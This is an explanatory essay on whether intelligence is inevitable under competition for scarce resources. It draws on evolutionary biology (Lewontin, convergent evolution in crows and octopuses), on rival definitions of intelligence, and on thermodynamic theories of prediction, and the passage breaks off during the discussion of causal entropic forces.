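# Is intelligence inevitable in complex systems with scarce resources?

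## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Evolutionary biologists have debated for decades whether intelligence is inevitable in complex systems with scarce resources, and physicists and artificial intelligence researchers have joined them. The claim is roughly that when many things compete under a resource constraint, those that use information well will get more resources and outlast the rest, so intelligence should arise by default on Earth, on other planets and perhaps in machines. A resource constraint is a limit on energy, matter, time, memory or computation that forces a trade-off between uses. Intelligence here means using information to act flexibly and solve problems. It comes in grades, and the highest known grade is human-level intelligence, which consists of open-ended abstract thought, language and cumulative technology.

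Views on whether intelligence is inevitable fall into three groups. The "expected" view, held in different forms by the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris and the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is that competition repeatedly pushes living things towards intelligence. The "accident" view is that human-level intelligence was a fluke of one lineage. It is associated with the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the biologist Ernst Mayr, whose verdict "It doesn't pay to be smart" appears in PBS's *Is Intelligent Life Inevitable?*. The "conditional" view is that intelligence evolves where its benefits justify the large amount of energy brains use, and not elsewhere.

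### Five links

The claim sounds like one proposition but is really a chain. For competition to end in something like a human mind, all of the following have to hold:

1. The system contains things that copy themselves, with variation that the copies inherit.
2. Some variants use information better than others.
3. What those variants gain by it exceeds what it costs them.
4. The pressure continues after behaviour is already good enough to get by.
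5. The process reaches general, human-level ability.

A chain of five plausible steps can still lead to an implausible conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each step holds with probability 0.8 if the earlier ones hold. All five then hold with probability 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one third. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and they surely differ from step to step.

*Intelligence as information processing* (Gershenson, 2021) plainly states the view that intelligence is to be expected: its increase is "a natural tendency of evolution", whether in brains, swarms or machines. Gershenson argues that complex ecosystems select for organisms that process more information, and that those organisms make the ecosystem more complex in turn. This feedback would explain a continuing pressure towards intelligence, but it doesn't by itself show that the process leads to language or technology.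 Gershenson also grants that the resources intelligence requires limit it, and that individuals can "offload" information processing onto their group or surroundings and lose some of their own ability as a result.

### Selection needs copying, and it does not need scarcity

Selection is the change in a population that follows when heritable variants leave different numbers of copies. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced it to three conditions: individuals differ in their traits, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these traits. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a 1985 version in which Lewontin called the conditions "necessary as well as sufficient". The conditions don't specify how inheritance works. It can be genetic or cultural, and the conditions don't rule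 out computer programs.

Scarcity is missing from the list, which may surprise anyone who learned natural selection as a struggle over too little food. Darwin did come to the idea through Malthus's essay on overpopulation, but Lewontin points out that competition for a resource in short supply "is not integral to the argument". His example is two strains of bacteria in more nutrient broth than they can use. If one strain divides every $a$ minutes and the other every $b$ minutes, then after $t$ minutes the ratio of the first to the second has changed by a factor of

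$$2^{\,t\,(1/a - 1/b)}$$

and the faster strain takes over the population although neither has gone short of anything. There is no term for the food supply.

Scarcity changes which variants spread. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, into a test tube with its four building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants. When building blocks were scarce, a mutant that copied faster under those conditions spread, possibly because it altered the enzyme's shape and made it more efficient. Another mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1. By the formula above, 41 minutes of unchecked growth at those rates would increase the ratio of mutant to original about 1,400-fold. Without the chemical, both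 doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other.

The test tube had copying, heritable variation and a real shortage, and the result was a molecule that was better at getting copied. Nothing in the tube learned anything. A test tube is a poor model of a planet, but the experiment does show that selection under scarcity can produce efficiency without producing intelligence. To produce intelligence, selection also needs variants that differ in how they use information and benefit from the difference.

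A system can be complex and depend on limited energy without being able to accumulate improvements. A hurricane, for example, has an intricate structure, runs on heat from warm seawater, and weakens when that heat runs out, but it leaves no offspring that inherit its eye wall or its path. Long-lived storms make up a larger share of the storms present at any moment than of the storms that form. This is only sorting, because each new storm starts from scratch and no improvement can build on an earlier one.

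Stars are a slightly harder case because they have something like ancestors. Later stars form from material that dying stars throw out. But the debris of many stars mixes in the gas clouds, and a new star's mass, which largely determines how it burns and how long it lasts, depends on how its cloud collapses. A star that used its hydrogen unusually efficiently would therefore not leave more stars like itself. Lewontin makes the same distinction in chemistry, reporting an account of life's origin in which the early Earth held a variety of complex organic molecules. There was "no possibility of natural selection" among them because none served as a template for its own production.

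In a comment on a forum post, geduardo (2022, *The harnessing of complexity*) writes that complexity is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, and that a star might be complex without being intelligent. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) similarly argues that having many states does not make a "merely ornate dynamical system" intelligent, because intelligence depends on whether a system's structure helps it to predict, choose or recover.

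Some physicists would put less weight on copying. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) conjectures that in systems driven hard by a flow of energy, bottlenecks favour internal predictive control, so that intelligence emerges as an efficient way of using the flow, "not as a biological anomaly". The paper describes the structures that speed up the flow as "selected for over time". The main question is what does the selecting where nothing copies itself.

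### How likely, and how much intelligence

"Intelligence arises from competition" can mean at least three things. The first is that intelligence is possible, which the existence of humans shows. The second is that selection favours intelligence, so that it evolves more often than it would under random drift. The third is that intelligence is nearly certain to evolve given enough time. Only the third makes intelligence "inevitable", but much of the evidence people cite for inevitability shows only that selection sometimes favours intelligence.

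The phrase "given enough time" also hides a number. As a crude model, let the chance of human-level intelligence be the same in every century, with an average wait of $T$ years, on a planet that stays habitable for $L$ years. The probability that it arises at all is then

$$P = 1 - e^{-L/T}.$$

If the average wait is a tenth of the habitable period, $P$ is above 99.99%. If the wait is ten times the habitable period, $P$ is under 10%. In both cases, selection could favour intelligence by shortening a wait that would otherwise be even longer. Showing that intelligence is inevitable therefore requires estimating how the wait compares with the time available, which can't be done by listing cases where cleverness was useful.

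The Conversation's *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life* presents a choice between "a probable outcome of natural selection" and "an improbable fluke". That is a fair framing for human-level minds, but it leaves little room for the possibility that selection favours intelligence under some conditions and works against it under others.

The claim's meaning also depends on the grade of intelligence. Simple learning, which links one event with another, is near the bottom. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a cat that has learnt to hide when it hears the word "vet". A more demanding grade is using stored information to find one's way. Ants, for example, can remember patterns and use them to retrace a path to food without a scent trail. Above that is dealing flexibly with other minds, which includes the imitation and deception that researchers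 look for in apes. At the human level, abstract thought can be about any subject, and each generation builds on the tools and words of the one before.

These grades are a rough ordering and don't imply that every lineage is moving up through them. An animal may do well at one kind of task and badly at another, and the test can mislead. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who relied on lights and shapes might grade the rat too low.

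The claim can be made at a different strength for each grade of intelligence, and people often talk past one another as a result. Someone can consistently think that simple learning is nearly certain wherever animals evolve, that selection often favours flexible problem-solving, and that human-level intelligence was merely possible. Evidence about ants is relevant to the low grades, and to the high grades only if something connects the two. The last two links of the chain are claims that such a connection exists.

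### Whether scarcity belongs in the definition

A definition of intelligence can settle the question without any evidence from animals. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) starts from the fact that living things maintain their internal order by exchanging energy and matter with their surroundings, and concludes that intelligence is "an inherent consequence" of this activity. The paper says that this may blur the line between intelligence and life, and describes the merger as useful. It may be useful for some purposes, but if everything alive is intelligent, then intelligence is inevitable whenever life is, and we can no longer ask whether living things will become intelligent.

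Gershenson's definition is nearly as wide. An agent is intelligent if it transforms information to increase its "satisfaction", the degree to which it has fulfilled its goals, and an observer has to decide what those goals are. Plants and bacterial colonies qualify. His "natural tendency" towards intelligence is a tendency towards more intelligence in this wide sense, which is quite different from a tendency towards beings that can do astronomy.

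The sharpest dispute concerns scarcity itself. Legg and Hutter surveyed the definitions that psychologists and AI researchers had proposed and distilled them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula. An agent $\pi$ has the universal intelligence

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

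where the sum runs over every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore weigh more than complicated ones. (Not everyone accepts the weights: *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the definition as a conscientious effort but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind them.) Nowhere does the formula charge the agent for memory or computing time. The agent with the highest possible score, a theoretical construction named AIXI, assumes unlimited computation.

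Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition of intelligence, arguing that including them is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent has them and the definition need not mention them. If some new kind of computer escaped them, it would be odd to deny that the immensely capable machines that resulted were intelligent. They also argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They consider efficiency an engineering goal that matters, but separate from intelligence.

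The computer scientist Pei Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, takes the opposite view and defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He breaks this insufficiency into three requirements. The system must be finite. It must work in real time, meaning that tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It must also be open to tasks it doesn't already know how to do. "Insufficient" is a stronger word than "limited". A pocket calculator has little memory, but it has all the memory and procedures its sums require, so on Wang's account it can compute without intelligence.

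He replies to Legg and Hutter in an online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He concedes that every theory idealises, but argues that one that leaves out a defining feature of its subject has become a theory of something else. He also argues that a system with limited resources need not come to resemble an unlimited one as its resources grow. In the 2019 paper he adds that all the intelligence tests he knows of have an explicit or implicit time limit, and that people do not usually regard checking every possibility and picking the best as an intelligent way to solve a problem. He does not call the rival definition wrong, but treats it as a definition of something different.

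The rat, I think it fair to say on Wang's behalf, misses him.

His definition concerns how a system behaves when it lacks the knowledge or time to find a perfect answer, a situation that clever rats and clever humans both face. It does not divide ability by brain size, so this objection to definitions that do does not apply to it.

The choice of definition affects how much of the claim about scarcity is an empirical question. Under Wang's definition, intelligence cannot exist without scarcity, because a system with everything it needs has no occasion for intelligence. Part of the claim is therefore true by definition. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the connection is entirely empirical, and scarcity might promote intelligence, hinder it or make no difference. The disagreement continues, and *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, from October 2026, again includes finite energy, time and memory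 in its definition.

To test the claim on animals, it is better to use a definition of intelligence that leaves scarcity out, such as using information to act flexibly and solve problems. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), replying to Wang, suggest a step in this direction. They would give success at tasks a slightly larger role, which they think brings the definition closer to how people apply the word to animals and human experts. Success at breeding should not count, however, because, as Legg and Hutter remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if the number of offspring were the measure.

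Even Wang's definition only makes scarcity necessary for intelligence, while the claim is that scarcity produces it. Wang does not think it always would. He counts adaptation as intelligence only when it happens within a single system's lifetime, so a bacterial lineage that evolves resistance to a drug has adapted without being intelligent. He also holds that instinct, a fixed ability, is usually simpler and more efficient than intelligence in a fairly static environment, and that neither works in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence does better than instinct only where the world changes, but not too fast or too radically for past experience to be a guide.

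## The case that competition for scarce resources leads to intelligence

If Wang is right, intelligence does better than instinct only where the world keeps changing at a pace that learning can follow. People who expect intelligence to evolve can point to other creatures as the source of such change. Much of any creature's environment consists of others that compete with it, eat it, feed it or breed with it, and they also evolve and learn. Goats face the same cliffs in every generation, but escaping leopards gets harder as leopards get better at catching goats.

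### How the arms race works

Agüera y Arcas, who founded a research group at Google, builds a general theory on this point in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). The chapter *Cybernetics*, in Antikythera's online edition, contrasts animals with a bacterium swimming towards food. The food molecules don't flee, so the bacterium is in effect playing a single-player game, whereas a wolf and a rabbit each have to predict an animal that is predicting them. Agüera y Arcas traces this mutual prediction to the origin of sex, probably about two billion years ago, after which organisms had to recognise suitable members of their own species, and to the spread of hunting in the Cambrian explosion, 538.8 million years ago. The scarce resource behind hunting is usable energy, and every animal is a potential meal because its body stores that energy in concentrated form.

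Suppose a wolf closing on a rabbit has to go left or right, and that rabbits dodge left 80% of the time. A wolf that picks a side at random catches its rabbit half the time, while one that has noticed the habit always goes left and succeeds 80% of the time. When food is short, the wolves that notice leave more pups. More and more of the surviving rabbits then lack the habit, perhaps because they watch which way the wolf is leaning and go the other way. Always going left stops working, and wolves that can fake a lean catch more rabbits. Each improvement in one species makes the other's environment harder to predict, and so increases the advantage of predicting it better. After many rounds, both species are better at prediction, though the wolves may be no better fed and the rabbits no safer.

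Rabbits have a simpler way to escape, though, which is to dodge at random. If a rabbit dodges each way half the time, with no pattern, a wolf's intelligence has no effect on how often it catches the rabbit. Moths do something similar by fluttering chaotically. A bat flies faster than a moth and has a much larger brain, so it would anticipate any plan the moth could make. Startled cockroaches also run in partly random directions. Agüera y Arcas calls randomness the "low road" to being unpredictable.

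Antikythera's *Other Minds*, a later chapter, describes the high road. An animal that learns is hard to predict because its behaviour depends on a private history that a stranger can't see. An animal that can model its opponent can also work out what the opponent expects and do something else. Both abilities need a more capable brain than random fluttering does, so the arms race can stall wherever fluttering is good enough. It is more likely to continue where acting randomly won't help and an animal has to predict others, such as when it stalks prey or keeps an ally.

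*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders, is a good example of a hunter with dangerous prey. These spiders are a centimetre long or less, and they prefer to eat other spiders, which may be twice their size and able to eat them. *Portia* plucks the victim's web to imitate a trapped insect and learns by trial and error which signals work on which species. In the laboratory it has learned to fool species that it would never meet in the wild. It also makes detours of up to an hour, during which it may move away from its prey and lose sight of it. Agüera y Arcas takes this as evidence that the spider keeps track of what its prey knows, though he allows in a note that it may have the skill without understanding it. Even on the more cautious reading, *Portia* solves problems flexibly with a very small brain.

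Agüera y Arcas contrasts this with the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside, and then pulls it in. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the check, the wasp put it back and checked again. He could repeat the trick dozens of times. Agüera y Arcas suggests that the routine is so rigid because no other animal was moving crickets to trick the wasp while it evolved. He thinks the same wasp would be much less predictable when hunting. That would fit the arms-race account, but it is his expectation, not a finding. Fabre also found another population of the same species that the trick didn't fool.

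### Rivals of the same species

In the 1970s the neuropsychologist Nicholas Humphrey spent a few months at a gorilla research station in Rwanda. Food was abundant and easy to harvest, there were few predators, and the gorillas did little but eat, sleep and play. Yet gorillas have large brains, and fossils suggest that those brains grew over time. A shortage of food therefore seems unlikely to explain their intelligence. Humphrey concluded that the main use of a creative intellect is to hold a society together. Other researchers agree that social pressures drove intelligence but emphasize rivalry and scheming.

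On this account, the scarce resources are social ones rather than food. Mates, allies, rank and help with raising young are scarce even in a forest full of food, because gorillas can't all outrank each other, however much they have to eat. Agüera y Arcas describes a resulting race in which an animal with a slightly larger brain can keep track of more relationships and, on average, leaves slightly more descendants. Those descendants are harder to keep track of, so every other animal in the group needs a larger brain to do as well as before.

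The amount to keep track of grows quickly. Someone with 20 classmates who all know one another has 20 relationships of their own to follow, and about $20 \times 20 = 400$ more if they also follow how the classmates get on with each other. In general there are up to

$$n^k$$

things to know about $n$ companions at depth $k$, where each further level adds another person's view of the rest. At the third level, 20 classmates give 8,000. Nobody tracks all of this, but the formula does show why a modest increase in group size or social insight could demand a lot more brain.

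The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar and his colleagues found that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, makes up a larger share of the brain in monkeys and apes that live in larger groups. The race would produce this pattern, but so would a one-way process in which some other pressure enlarged brains and the larger brains then made larger groups possible. The correlation alone therefore can't show that there was a feedback loop.

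Gershenson proposes a feedback between complex organisms and complex ecosystems, which extends Dunbar's idea beyond social groups. He describes an ecosystem as information that an organism has to process to survive. Other organisms are part of that ecosystem, so when one becomes more complex, the rest have more to process.

Gershenson applies the argument at several scales, from cells to cultures, and counts an insect colony as an agent because selection acts on whole colonies. "Increasing intelligence" can therefore mean that a colony becomes more capable through offloading while each ant becomes simpler. Something similar may have happened to people. Agüera y Arcas points to a recent fall in human brain size, which he suggests may have come with the division of labour.

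The weak step in Gershenson's argument is the inference from complex surroundings to complex organisms. An organism has to process only the information that affects its own survival and reproduction, and often that is very little. A tapeworm, for example, lives inside a complex animal but survives without eyes or a gut. Gershenson identifies a pressure toward intelligence in complex ecosystems, but he does not estimate how strong the feedback is, so it remains unclear from his argument how often that pressure outweighs the disadvantages of intelligence.

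### Partners that merge

Agüera y Arcas gives cooperation at least as large a role as conflict. Antikythera's *Preface* defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future", and adds that living things do this in an environment made up of one another. In an interview, *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025), he says he isn't sure life and intelligence are different things. Under this definition, as under others this broad, all living things have some intelligence, so his theory has to explain why intelligence would later increase.

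Agüera y Arcas's explanation starts with two organisms that depend on each other. Each does better if it can anticipate the other. Their predictions have to stay imperfect, because a fully predictable partner brings nothing that the other lacks. As the dependence deepens, the two may merge into a single organism, which biologists call symbiogenesis. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued that this process was central to the evolution of complex cells. Agüera y Arcas uses the word more broadly, to include cells joining into bodies, bees into hives and people into societies.

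The Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* reports how he connects merging with intelligence. He considers living things to be literally computers, so two that cooperate make a parallel computer. Enough repetitions of this produce a massively parallel one, such as a nervous system. In conversation with Gabrieli Buchet, he argues that merging also gives evolution a direction that random mutation alone would not, because parts have to exist before anything can be made out of them. He bases his account of how the process began on computer experiments in which random programs started to copy themselves.

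He told Gabrieli Buchet that the theory still needs work to become mathematically rigorous, and that only a minority of biologists regard merging as the main driver of evolution. Plants are also a problem for the step from merging to intelligence. Their cells have one more major merger in their past than animal cells, but no plant has a nervous system. Both kinds of cell contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that moved into another cell. Plant cells also contain chloroplasts, which descend from other bacteria and capture sunlight. The extra merger may even be part of the reason plants have no nervous system, because it let them get energy without moving around to find food.

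Merging can also reduce what the partners do for themselves. Mitochondria, for example, have lost most of their free-living ancestors' genes. So the theory explains rather well how life became more complex, but the arms race, or something like it, is still needed to explain why some of that complexity came to be used for prediction.

### What has evolved more than once

If competition regularly leads to intelligence, intelligence should have evolved more than once. Conway Morris (2024) argues in *Eyes to See, Brains to Think* that it has, using cases of convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve a similar trait. He starts with the camera eye, which forms an image through a single lens. Humans and octopuses both have one, and it has evolved at least seven times, including once in a jellyfish. The compound eye, the main alternative, has evolved at least four times. Conway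 Morris is confident that any astronomers on other planets also have camera eyes.

The argument is that physics allows only a few good ways to form an image, so lineages that need one keep evolving the same designs. Conway Morris thinks the same may hold for minds, and that deep in the nervous system there may be "only one mentality". He cites birds, especially crows. He takes their social play, song and tool-making as signs that sentience, the capacity to feel, is "an evolutionary inevitability" and a first step towards grasping abstract possibilities. However, tool-making is more direct evidence of problem-solving than of feeling, and problem-solving is what bears on whether intelligence is inevitable.

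The philosophers Shulman and Bostrom (2012) list several of these animals in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, with estimates of when each last shared an ancestor with humans. For elephants, the estimate is about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have a sense of number, appear to show empathy and can pass the mirror test, in which an animal must recognise its own reflection. A review that Shulman and Bostrom cite ranks elephants with the non-human great apes.

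Crows and ravens belong to the corvid family, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects, and pass on their ways of using them. They also deceive other birds to protect their hidden food, as we would expect from an arms race between thieves and hoarders.

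Octopuses are far more distant relatives, whose last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. They have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and they have good memories, communicate by sight and use tools. Bees are on the octopus's side of the split from humans. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, compared with somewhat under 100 billion in a human, but it can learn which flowers are worth visiting and direct its nestmates to them by dancing.

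Such cases are evidence of how easily intelligence evolves in a way that human intelligence is not. Because of an observation selection effect, people will always find that human-level intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was, but nothing guaranteed that they would also find clever crows. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of the planets that have observers like us. Finding it on Earth should make them consider the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. For the same reason, tool use in a lineage outside human ancestry supports the view that intelligence is easy to evolve over the view that it is hard. Philosophers disagree about the theory of evidence behind this calculation, but under its main rival the case for easily evolved intelligence is even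 stronger.

Octopuses are hard to explain if intelligence evolves mainly under social pressure. They mostly live alone, risk being eaten by their partners when they mate, and die too soon to raise their young. Agüera y Arcas offers three explanations. The first is that an unarmoured animal with a varied diet has to predict many kinds of predators and prey, which he counts as a kind of social life. The second is that octopuses may have been more sociable in the distant past. The third is that their eight arms, which hold three-fifths of their neurons and can exchange only limited information, may have become intelligent by having to predict one another. He presents this last idea as speculation and admits that it sounds absurd. The first explanation is the most plausible, but if hunting and hiding count as a social life, then nearly every animal has one, and the theory no longer predicts which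 animals should be intelligent.

### How independent the cases are

The wormlike ancestor of these lineages already had a simple nervous system, and Shulman and Bostrom think nervous systems evolved only once. The lineages' eyes also share parts inherited from that ancestor, including light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some regulatory genes, such as *PAX6*. The ancestor may have had other, less visible features that later made large brains possible, and those features may have taken extraordinary luck to evolve.

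Three probabilities help to separate what convergence shows from what it can't. Let $a$ be the chance that life on a planet produces an animal like that worm, $q$ the chance that some of its descendants reach the level of crows or octopuses, and $h$ the chance that one of those lineages goes on to human-level intelligence. The chance of the whole sequence is

$$P = a \times q \times h.$$

Crows, octopuses and elephants are evidence that $q$ is large. They are almost no evidence about $a$, because they all inherited the result of the same early event, and we would find that event in Earth's past however unlikely it was. If $a$ were one in a billion and $q$ were nearly 1, Earth would have as many clever animals as it does now, but almost no other planet with life would have any.

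Some of the cases are more independent than others. Elephants and apes both started with a mammal's brain, so elephants are mainly evidence that more than one lineage could build on it. Octopuses and bees are more independent cases because their lineages started from a worm-like ancestor.

Shulman and Bostrom's second objection concerns $h$. Similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, some of which may not extend to human-level ability. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but its methods don't easily transfer to other tasks. The octopus brain may be similarly limited. Octopus nerve fibres lack myelin, the fatty sheath that lets our nerves send signals quickly and with little energy, so a fast long-distance connection requires a very thick fibre, and there isn't room for many of them. A brain that has to do most of its processing locally might be hard to develop into one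 capable of abstract thought.

An example that avoids one of these objections is more open to the other. The more an animal's brain differs from ours, the more likely it is that its intelligence evolved independently, but the less we can learn from it about how human minds evolved. An elephant's brain resembles ours partly because of shared descent, while an octopus's brain evolved separately but may work in a fundamentally different way.

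Defenders of the expected view have answers to both. Shulman and Bostrom argue that, despite shared ancestry, convergence still rules out many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. The worm's nervous system was extremely primitive, and several lineages separately went from there to learning, memory and tool use, so those steps were probably not wildly improbable. Anyone who thought intelligence was hard to evolve because of those steps should now think it less hard. Agüera y Arcas would go further and deny that the early steps were difficult at all. He considers self-copying life easy to start and doesn't think intelligence requires neurons. But his evidence comes mainly from computer programs, which can't show how likely neurons were to evolve.

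Agüera y Arcas supports the idea that animal intelligence can be extended by pointing to the cortex of mammals, which consists largely of similar small circuits repeated many times. A larger cortex could have evolved through more copies of the same circuit, without any fundamentally new invention, just as snakes evolved when existing instructions for making vertebrae and ribs were repeated more times. In one experiment, researchers rerouted the optic nerves of baby ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see, and the rewired region developed a rougher version of the map normally found in the visual cortex. This suggests that the circuits are general-purpose, although Agüera y Arcas notes that other researchers dispute how far the cortex can change its function. The argument also covers only mammals, so crows and octopuses would each need their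 own way of scaling up.

In lecture slides, Shulman lists three possibilities consistent with the convergent evolution of intelligence in octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. It may instead be a hard step up from the level of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses. Or the common ancestor of these animals and humans may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend, and observers find themselves descended from such an animal because other designs never lead to observers. Choosing between these possibilities requires other evidence.

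Of the five links, the first two, copying and inherited variation, are already present in these animals. The animals best support the next two: some variants use information better than others, and in several distant lineages the gains must have exceeded the costs, or large brains would not have lasted. Convergence does not support the final link, from there to human-level ability, because none of these animals has reached it.

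The arms race matters most for the fourth link, continuing pressure, where the evidence is mixed. The worm that gave rise to octopuses and humans also gave rise to nematodes and earthworms, which have been evolving for just as long but have stayed simple. The claim that intelligence is inevitable on a planet could still hold, because clever animals can be almost certain to appear somewhere even if nearly every lineage stays simple. If each of 10,000 lineages independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming as clever as a crow, about ten would be expected to do so, and the chance that at least one would is above 99.99%.

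## The case that physics alone favours intelligence

An arms race needs animals that breed and pass on what made them successful. Some physicists and neuroscientists have looked for a pressure toward intelligence that needs neither reproduction nor inheritance and would act on any matter with energy flowing through it. If such a pressure existed, intelligence might be common even where nothing copies itself, and the chain of five links could start at the second. Four especially relevant proposals all borrow from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, but they use words such as "entropy" and "free energy" in different senses, so support for one isn't automatically support for the others.

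### The energy cost of useless memories

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, proved a theorem about a system, such as a protein molecule, that sits in surroundings at a fixed temperature while a fluctuating signal pushes it about. Each change in the signal does work on the system. The system then settles towards a new state and gives off heat. Its state depends on the signals it has received, so it holds some information about them, and if the signal has a pattern, part of that information is also about what comes next. The theorem puts a price on the rest:

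$$\frac{\langle W_{\text{diss}}\rangle}{k_B T} = I_{\text{mem}} - I_{\text{pred}}$$

$I_{\text{mem}}$ is the information that the system's state holds about the present signal, and $I_{\text{pred}}$ is the information that the same state holds about the next one. $\langle W_{\text{diss}}\rangle$ is the average work wasted as the signal changes, $T$ is the temperature, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Information is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Still and colleagues call the useless part of the memory "nostalgia". The system wastes additional energy while it settles, so over a whole run the nostalgia sets a minimum for the total waste.

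Suppose the signal is high or low at random, like a series of coin tosses, and the system copies it almost perfectly. The system then holds about one bit on the present toss and nothing on the next, so at room temperature each change of signal wastes about

$$k_B T \ln 2 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules}.$$

If the signal instead stays the same nine times in ten, the same memory holds 0.53 bits of information about the next signal, and the wasted energy falls to about $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. To waste as little energy as possible, a system with a memory must therefore remember what helps predict the future and forget the rest, whether or not it has genes, a brain or offspring.

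However, these amounts of energy are tiny. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the human senses gather about $10^9$ bits per second, while behaviour such as typing or memorising a deck of cards uses about 10. Suppose, as a worst case, that the brain briefly stored all billion bits and none of them predicted anything. By the theorem, this would waste about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ watts. *Information Thermodynamics* (Karbowski, 2024) puts the brain's power use at 10 to 20 watts, so eliminating all this nostalgia would save less than a trillionth of its energy. Other estimates of sensory input, collected in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), are nearer $10^7$ bits per second, which would make the saving a hundred times smaller.

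That calculation treats the brain as a single system, but its parts also signal to one another, and each could have its own nostalgia. The same comparison can be made for a single synapse, the junction between two neurons. Karbowski gives the energy needed to send one bit through a synapse as roughly $10^5\,k_B T$. If the bit is useless, the minimum energy loss under the theorem is $0.69\,k_B T$, less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy the synapse used to send it.

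Other estimates put real nervous systems far above the physical minimum. According to measurements cited in *Brain activity and cognition*, blowflies use about $5 \times 10^{-14}$ joules per bit of visual data, which is some 17 million times $k_B T \ln 2$. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, find that a neuron's computation gets $10^8$ times fewer bits per joule than the best possible. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* instead puts the brain's power at only 1.26 times the minimum, but describes its estimate of that minimum as "merely a rough reference". The human brain uses 20% of the body's energy, as Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports. On most of these estimates, though, nearly all of that energy goes to running neurons at all, whether or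 not their signals predict anything.

The theorem gives a better reason to expect predictive molecules than to expect clever animals. Many molecular machines run on ATP, the cell's chemical fuel, and each ATP molecule releases about $20\,k_B T$. One useless bit wastes at least 3.5% of that energy. Still and colleagues point out that some of these machines come close to 100% efficiency when driven in their natural way, so a few per cent could be significant.

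A more basic difficulty is that a system can avoid nostalgia by remembering nothing. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, worked through simple models in which the system and its surroundings each have two states, and found that nostalgia falls to zero as the system stops responding to its surroundings. They also calculated how much of the total waste is nostalgia. When the signal pushes only weakly on the system, the share is

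$$\phi = \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

where $r$ is how many times faster the surroundings change than the system responds. If the surroundings change nine times as fast, nostalgia makes up only a tenth of the waste.

Still and colleagues respond to the case of the system that remembers nothing by arguing that living things need memory, because biological functions require some match between a system and its environment. Once a system has memory, efficiency favours the predictive kind. This is reasonable, but it reintroduces natural selection. The theorem doesn't explain why anything should have a function, and Still and colleagues explain why efficiency would matter by referring to the competitive advantage it gives "reproducing organisms".

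Even then, efficiency doesn't always favour the best predictor. *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction* (2023) shows that the bits that tell a cell most about the future don't always take the fewest resources to obtain, so the best design for a fixed supply of resources gives up some predictive power. The pressure to predict is also limited by the complexity of the energy source. An engine that draws energy from a patterned signal needs a memory that matches the complexity of the pattern, according to *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization* (2024), so a simple source favours only a simple predictor. Finally, the 2012 theorem assumes that the system doesn't affect the signal, but animals change what they sense whenever they move, and this report's definition of intelligence includes flexible action.

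### A force towards more possible futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, made action the centre of their theory. They start from the number of different futures open to a system, which they measure with a quantity called causal path entropy:

$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(\text{path}\mid X)\,\ln \Pr(\text{path}\mid X)\; d(\text{path})$$

This is large when a system in state $X$ could follow many different paths over the next $\tau$ seconds, and small when it could follow only a few. They then propose a force that pushes the system towards states with more possible futures:

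$$F = T_c\,\nabla S_c(X,\tau)$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the direction and steepness of the increase, and $T_c$ sets how strong the force is.

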